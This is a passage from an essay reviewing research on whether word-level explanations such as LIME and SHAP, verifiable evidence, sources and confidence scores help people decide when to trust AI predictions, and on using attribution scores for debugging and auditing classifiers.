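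Invented facts are even harder to catch from the words LIME or SHAP highlights. If a lawyer asked for a precedent on an employer's liability and the model made up a case, the highlights would probably fall on "precedent", "employer" and "liability". A real citation would depend on those words too, and nothing in the question corresponds to the invented name.

When the prompt includes documents, more errors depend on the input. If a model repeats a false claim from a web page, attribution can lead the reader to that page, as it did with the joke about glue on pizza. If the model misreads a correct passage, the highlight will mark the right passage. The reader can find the mistake by reading that passage, but not by judging whether the highlight looks sensible.

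### From a few cases to the whole model

The LIME team also wanted a set of explained examples to help people decide whether to trust a model in general. Such examples can be strong evidence against a model. If one explanation shows that the model relies on a patient's identification number, the developer has a fault to investigate. Examples without a visible fault are much weaker evidence that the model can be trusted.

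If a false cue affects 2% of inputs, a reviewer who looks at ten random cases has an 82% chance of missing it. The reviewer would need to look at 149 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. SP-LIME may also leave out a rare cue, because it contributes little to overall importance.

Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, call a prediction trustworthy if it is correct and the reasoning behind it is plausible. They caution that a model as a whole may not be trustworthy even if most of its observed predictions are.

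For factual questions, explanations of individual answers are even weaker evidence about the model as a whole. If the explanations for 50 questions highlight "capital" and the country's name, the reader learns that the model uses the relevant words, but not whether it will get the fifty-first capital right. Checking its answers against an atlas would directly measure how often it is correct.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

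Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the beer-review experiment, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the model's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached that answer.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A model predicts that a route exists from the entrance to the exit, and its explanation is a drawing of the route. Finding a route may take a long search, but anyone can quickly check whether the drawn line crosses a wall. They compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The check can confirm the prediction but can't refute it, since an invalid route doesn't prove that no valid one exists.

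Highlighted text can work in the same way. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence with that fact in a trusted biography, the reader can accept the answer after reading the sentence. A sentence from an atlas would likewise settle the question about Australia. Both highlights contain the answer, whereas highlighted praise in a film review doesn't, because it doesn't show what is in the rest of the review.

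Fok and Weld add that a reader who does notice a bad reason still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no work.

They conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. Suppose a model recalled "Canberra" from its training and a separate program found a supporting sentence in an atlas. The reader could use that sentence to check the answer, even though it would not describe how the model reached it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also separates faithfulness from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, but warns that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's faults.

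To support their account, Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons. In 21, the explanations did not enable verification, and people working with the model did no better than the stronger of the two alone. In five, the explanations enabled verification, and the team did better than either alone. In the other three, the team did better than either alone, but it also did so when people saw only the model's predictions and confidence scores. Five of the comparisons used text highlights to show feature importance, and none of those highlights enabled verification.

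The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations enabled verification, and they did so after the results were published. The tasks also differed, so explanations may have helped with mazes and trivia questions for other reasons. Verification also comes in degrees, which makes the account harder to refute. A better test would keep the task the same and vary only how hard the answer is to check.

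### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, 731 participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the route to that exit drawn on the maze.

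The drawn route made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. Vasconcelos and colleagues' explanation is that solving a small maze takes little more effort than checking a route, but checking a route through a large maze is much easier than finding one.

Their other experiments fit this explanation. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion alone, presumably because people had to trace each step themselves. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents did reduce over-reliance. In a small exploratory test, the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

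These results are good evidence that over-reliance is not inevitable. People check more when checking is easier or the reward is higher. But whenever the suggestion was wrong, the researchers drew a route that passed through a wall, so every error came with visible proof. For the question about Australia, the equivalent would be an explanation that always contained an obvious contradiction when the model answered Sydney, which word highlights don't guarantee.

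A route drawn through a maze is also a proposed solution, whereas an attribution score measures how much part of the input influenced the model's output. The experiments therefore support Fok and Weld's account more than LIME or SHAP. At most, they suggest that highlights could help when they reduce how much text someone has to read to check an answer.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

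Explanations that mark parts of an input have improved some expert decisions. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested them on two inspection tasks. Workers at a Siemens factory judged whether electronic products in 200 images were defective, and 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the model's score for each image, and one group also saw a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the score.

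The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on normal images and the accuracy on abnormal images. The rows for wrong predictions come from how often people overruled those predictions.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
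| Wrong predictions followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Gap between the two rates | 79.9 points | 95.5 points | 30.1 points | 32.9 points |

In the factory study, workers who saw the heatmap followed more right predictions and fewer wrong ones than workers who didn't, as supporters of explanation hope. Their average balanced accuracy slightly exceeded the model's 95.6%. Both groups took about five seconds per image. Both also saw the same scores, so the heatmap probably caused the improvement.

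The radiologists' accuracy also improved, but they followed more of the model's incorrect predictions as well as more of its correct ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates barely changed, so most of their gain came from relying more on a model that was usually right. They detected 90.4% of lesions both with and without heatmaps, and the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

Ease of verification plausibly explains the difference. A factory worker could compare the marked region with a picture of a faultless product, which everyone had beside the image, so a missing component was easy to confirm. A faint shadow on an X-ray may remain ambiguous even when the radiologist knows where to look.

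Some text tasks resemble the factory task. If a model reports that a contract contains an arbitration clause, a lawyer can check this by reading the highlighted clause. But no single word can confirm that a long review is favourable overall, however strongly it influenced the model. The study by Senoner and colleagues therefore indirectly supports highlighting passages that people can check, but offers little support for colouring words by their influence on an overall judgement.

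### Automating the judgement of relevance

If people often misjudge highlighted words, software might judge them instead. Tung and colleagues propose this in a method called TOKI, which they describe as an automated "trustworthiness oracle". In software testing, an oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's output is acceptable. TOKI works in four steps:

1. Explain the classifier's correct predictions on its training data, for example with LIME, and collect the influential words for each category.
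2. Group words with similar meanings, and keep the groups closest in meaning to the category's name as its keywords.
3. For a new prediction, add up the scores of influential words related to the keywords, and separately add up the rest.
4. Approve the prediction if the related words have at least as high a total.

For example, if a classifier labels an article "sport" because of "goal" (0.30), "match" (0.20) and "Tuesday" (0.10), the related words total 0.50 and the unrelated one 0.10, so TOKI classifies the prediction as trustworthy.

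Tung and colleagues compared TOKI's verdicts on about 8,000 predictions with labels based on human judgements. Their main measure combines success on trustworthy and untrustworthy predictions, with a maximum of 1. TOKI scored between 0.79 and 0.85 with LIME, while the simple rule of approving predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 scored between about 0.3 and 0.6. In the abstract, they claim 142% higher accuracy than this rule, but in the detailed results TOKI's accuracy is between 1 and 29 percentage points higher.

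The larger problem for calibrated trust is that the test included only correct predictions. TOKI estimates whether people would find the reasons for a correct label relevant, and the test does not show whether it can tell a right label from a wrong one. Tung and colleagues compare confidence with the plausibility of the reasons and conclude that confidence is a poor guide to trustworthiness. Their experiment does not show how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, which is what a reader needs to know.

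Under a rule of this kind, an explanation that highlights praise in a review would pass even if the model had wrongly labelled the review favourable. A correct label based on "3 out of 10" might fail, because numbers are not close in meaning to "negative". The words "capital" and "Australia" are equally relevant to the two answers about Australia.

TOKI could still help a developer choose which of several thousand predictions to inspect first, but it is slow for live predictions. With LIME and BERT-style classifiers, it took about one and a half to three minutes per prediction on a laptop, mostly to compute the explanations.

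### Confidence, sources and evidence

Calibrated confidence scores can help a reader who has to act on one answer. If the first model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.97 and the second gives "Sydney" 0.55, the reader has a reason to check the second answer. In the beer-review experiment, adding LIME's highlights to a confidence score brought no significant benefit. But the score is misleading when a model gives a wrong answer a high probability, and it doesn't help the reader find the right answer.

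In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested signals within the answer itself. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

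The explanations in this study were supporting details written by a language model, and were not presented as descriptions of its internal reasoning. They made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. For example, an explanation might call Sydney the capital of Australia and then place the national parliament in Canberra. The evidence is limited because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained inconsistencies. These inconsistencies arose naturally, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. A false explanation can also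 be consistent, in which case readers would not have this clue.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that the benefit may have come more from the linked sites' credibility than from their content. Kim's team had vetted the sources for quality, but real systems sometimes cite pages that do not exist or do not support the systems' claims. A reader who trusts a link without opening it would miss this.

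Warren and colleagues instead showed participants the evidence alongside the answer. They asked 208 crowd workers to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims, each with two documents that opened in the same window. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. For each claim, participants chose between using the model's prediction and doing more research.

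One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model classified this as false, with 31% certainty. A document explained that the claim distorted a quotation, and that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. A participant could check the verdict against that document without knowing how the model worked.

Participants used the model's prediction 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of decisions, more than any other source of information. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and those without written explanations were the most likely to do so. The explanations may have reduced how much some participants had to read, but they may also have discouraged some checking.

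The experiment can't show how much the evidence improved decisions, because every group had it. Participants also knew that the researchers considered the documents reasonably reliable, an assurance that few people have online. And a cautious person may sensibly choose "do more research" even when the model is right, so that choice is not the same as rejecting the answer. The results are consistent with Fok and Weld's account but do not test it directly.

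The researchers chose the claims so that high and low certainty percentages occurred equally often with right and wrong verdicts, which made certainty useless as a guide. People still used 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. A confidence score can therefore mislead people unless someone has checked that it is calibrated for the task.

Evidence takes time to read. In a pilot version that asked whether each claim was true or false, people often read the documents and ignored the model, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit. Someone who has to read everything to check an answer may gain little from the model. Evidence is most useful when a short passage can settle a question that would otherwise take a long search.

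### Testing a suspicion

Debugging is a much better use for attribution scores, and Fok and Weld explicitly exclude it from their argument. A developer can treat a highlight as a hypothesis and test it on the model.

Tung and colleagues describe a BERT classifier that correctly labelled an Amazon review negative. The words LIME ranked as most important included "back", "the", "anything" and "through", none of which expresses an opinion. When the researchers removed some of these words, the label changed to positive, although the review still contained "too slow" and "give up". They then added "back", "through" and "anything" to a favourable review without changing its meaning, and the classifier labelled it negative.

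A common kind of robustness test had missed the fault. Neither small edits by an automated tool nor ten synonyms substituted by hand changed the original label. The researchers got a specific hypothesis from LIME, and the insertion test supported it without relying on LIME's scores.

One example does not show how common the fault is. A developer could add the suspect words to 1,000 favourable reviews and add other, equally neutral words to copies of the same reviews. If the suspect words change 200 labels and the others change 10, the classifier has a fault worth fixing. Inserting words in natural sentences also avoids much of the uncertainty that deletion creates by breaking the text.

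Tung and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale by using TOKI's word lists to choose replacement words that might fool a classifier. Their attacks changed the label of 36% of Amazon reviews, compared with 19% for a standard attack, and 80% of one set of film reviews, compared with 65%. The difference almost disappeared on two older datasets with simpler models. Explanations from many predictions thus contained usable information about several classifiers' weaknesses.

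This use requires much less than calibrated trust does. The scores don't have to be exact, because the developer can rule out a false lead with only a few model runs. Good reasons also don't have to go with correct answers, because the developer can measure accuracy on labelled data. A patient or manager reading a single prediction usually has no labelled data and can't experiment. The main risk for the developer is taking a lack of suspicious words as proof that the model is sound.

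Auditors can work in the same way to check whether a model uses information it should ignore. Suppose a program for ranking job applications gives a high score to the name of a women's college. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the applicant would do the job well. They can replace the college with a comparable mixed one in several hundred applications, which takes an afternoon, and see how the rankings change. If the rankings hardly change, the suspicion was probably wrong.
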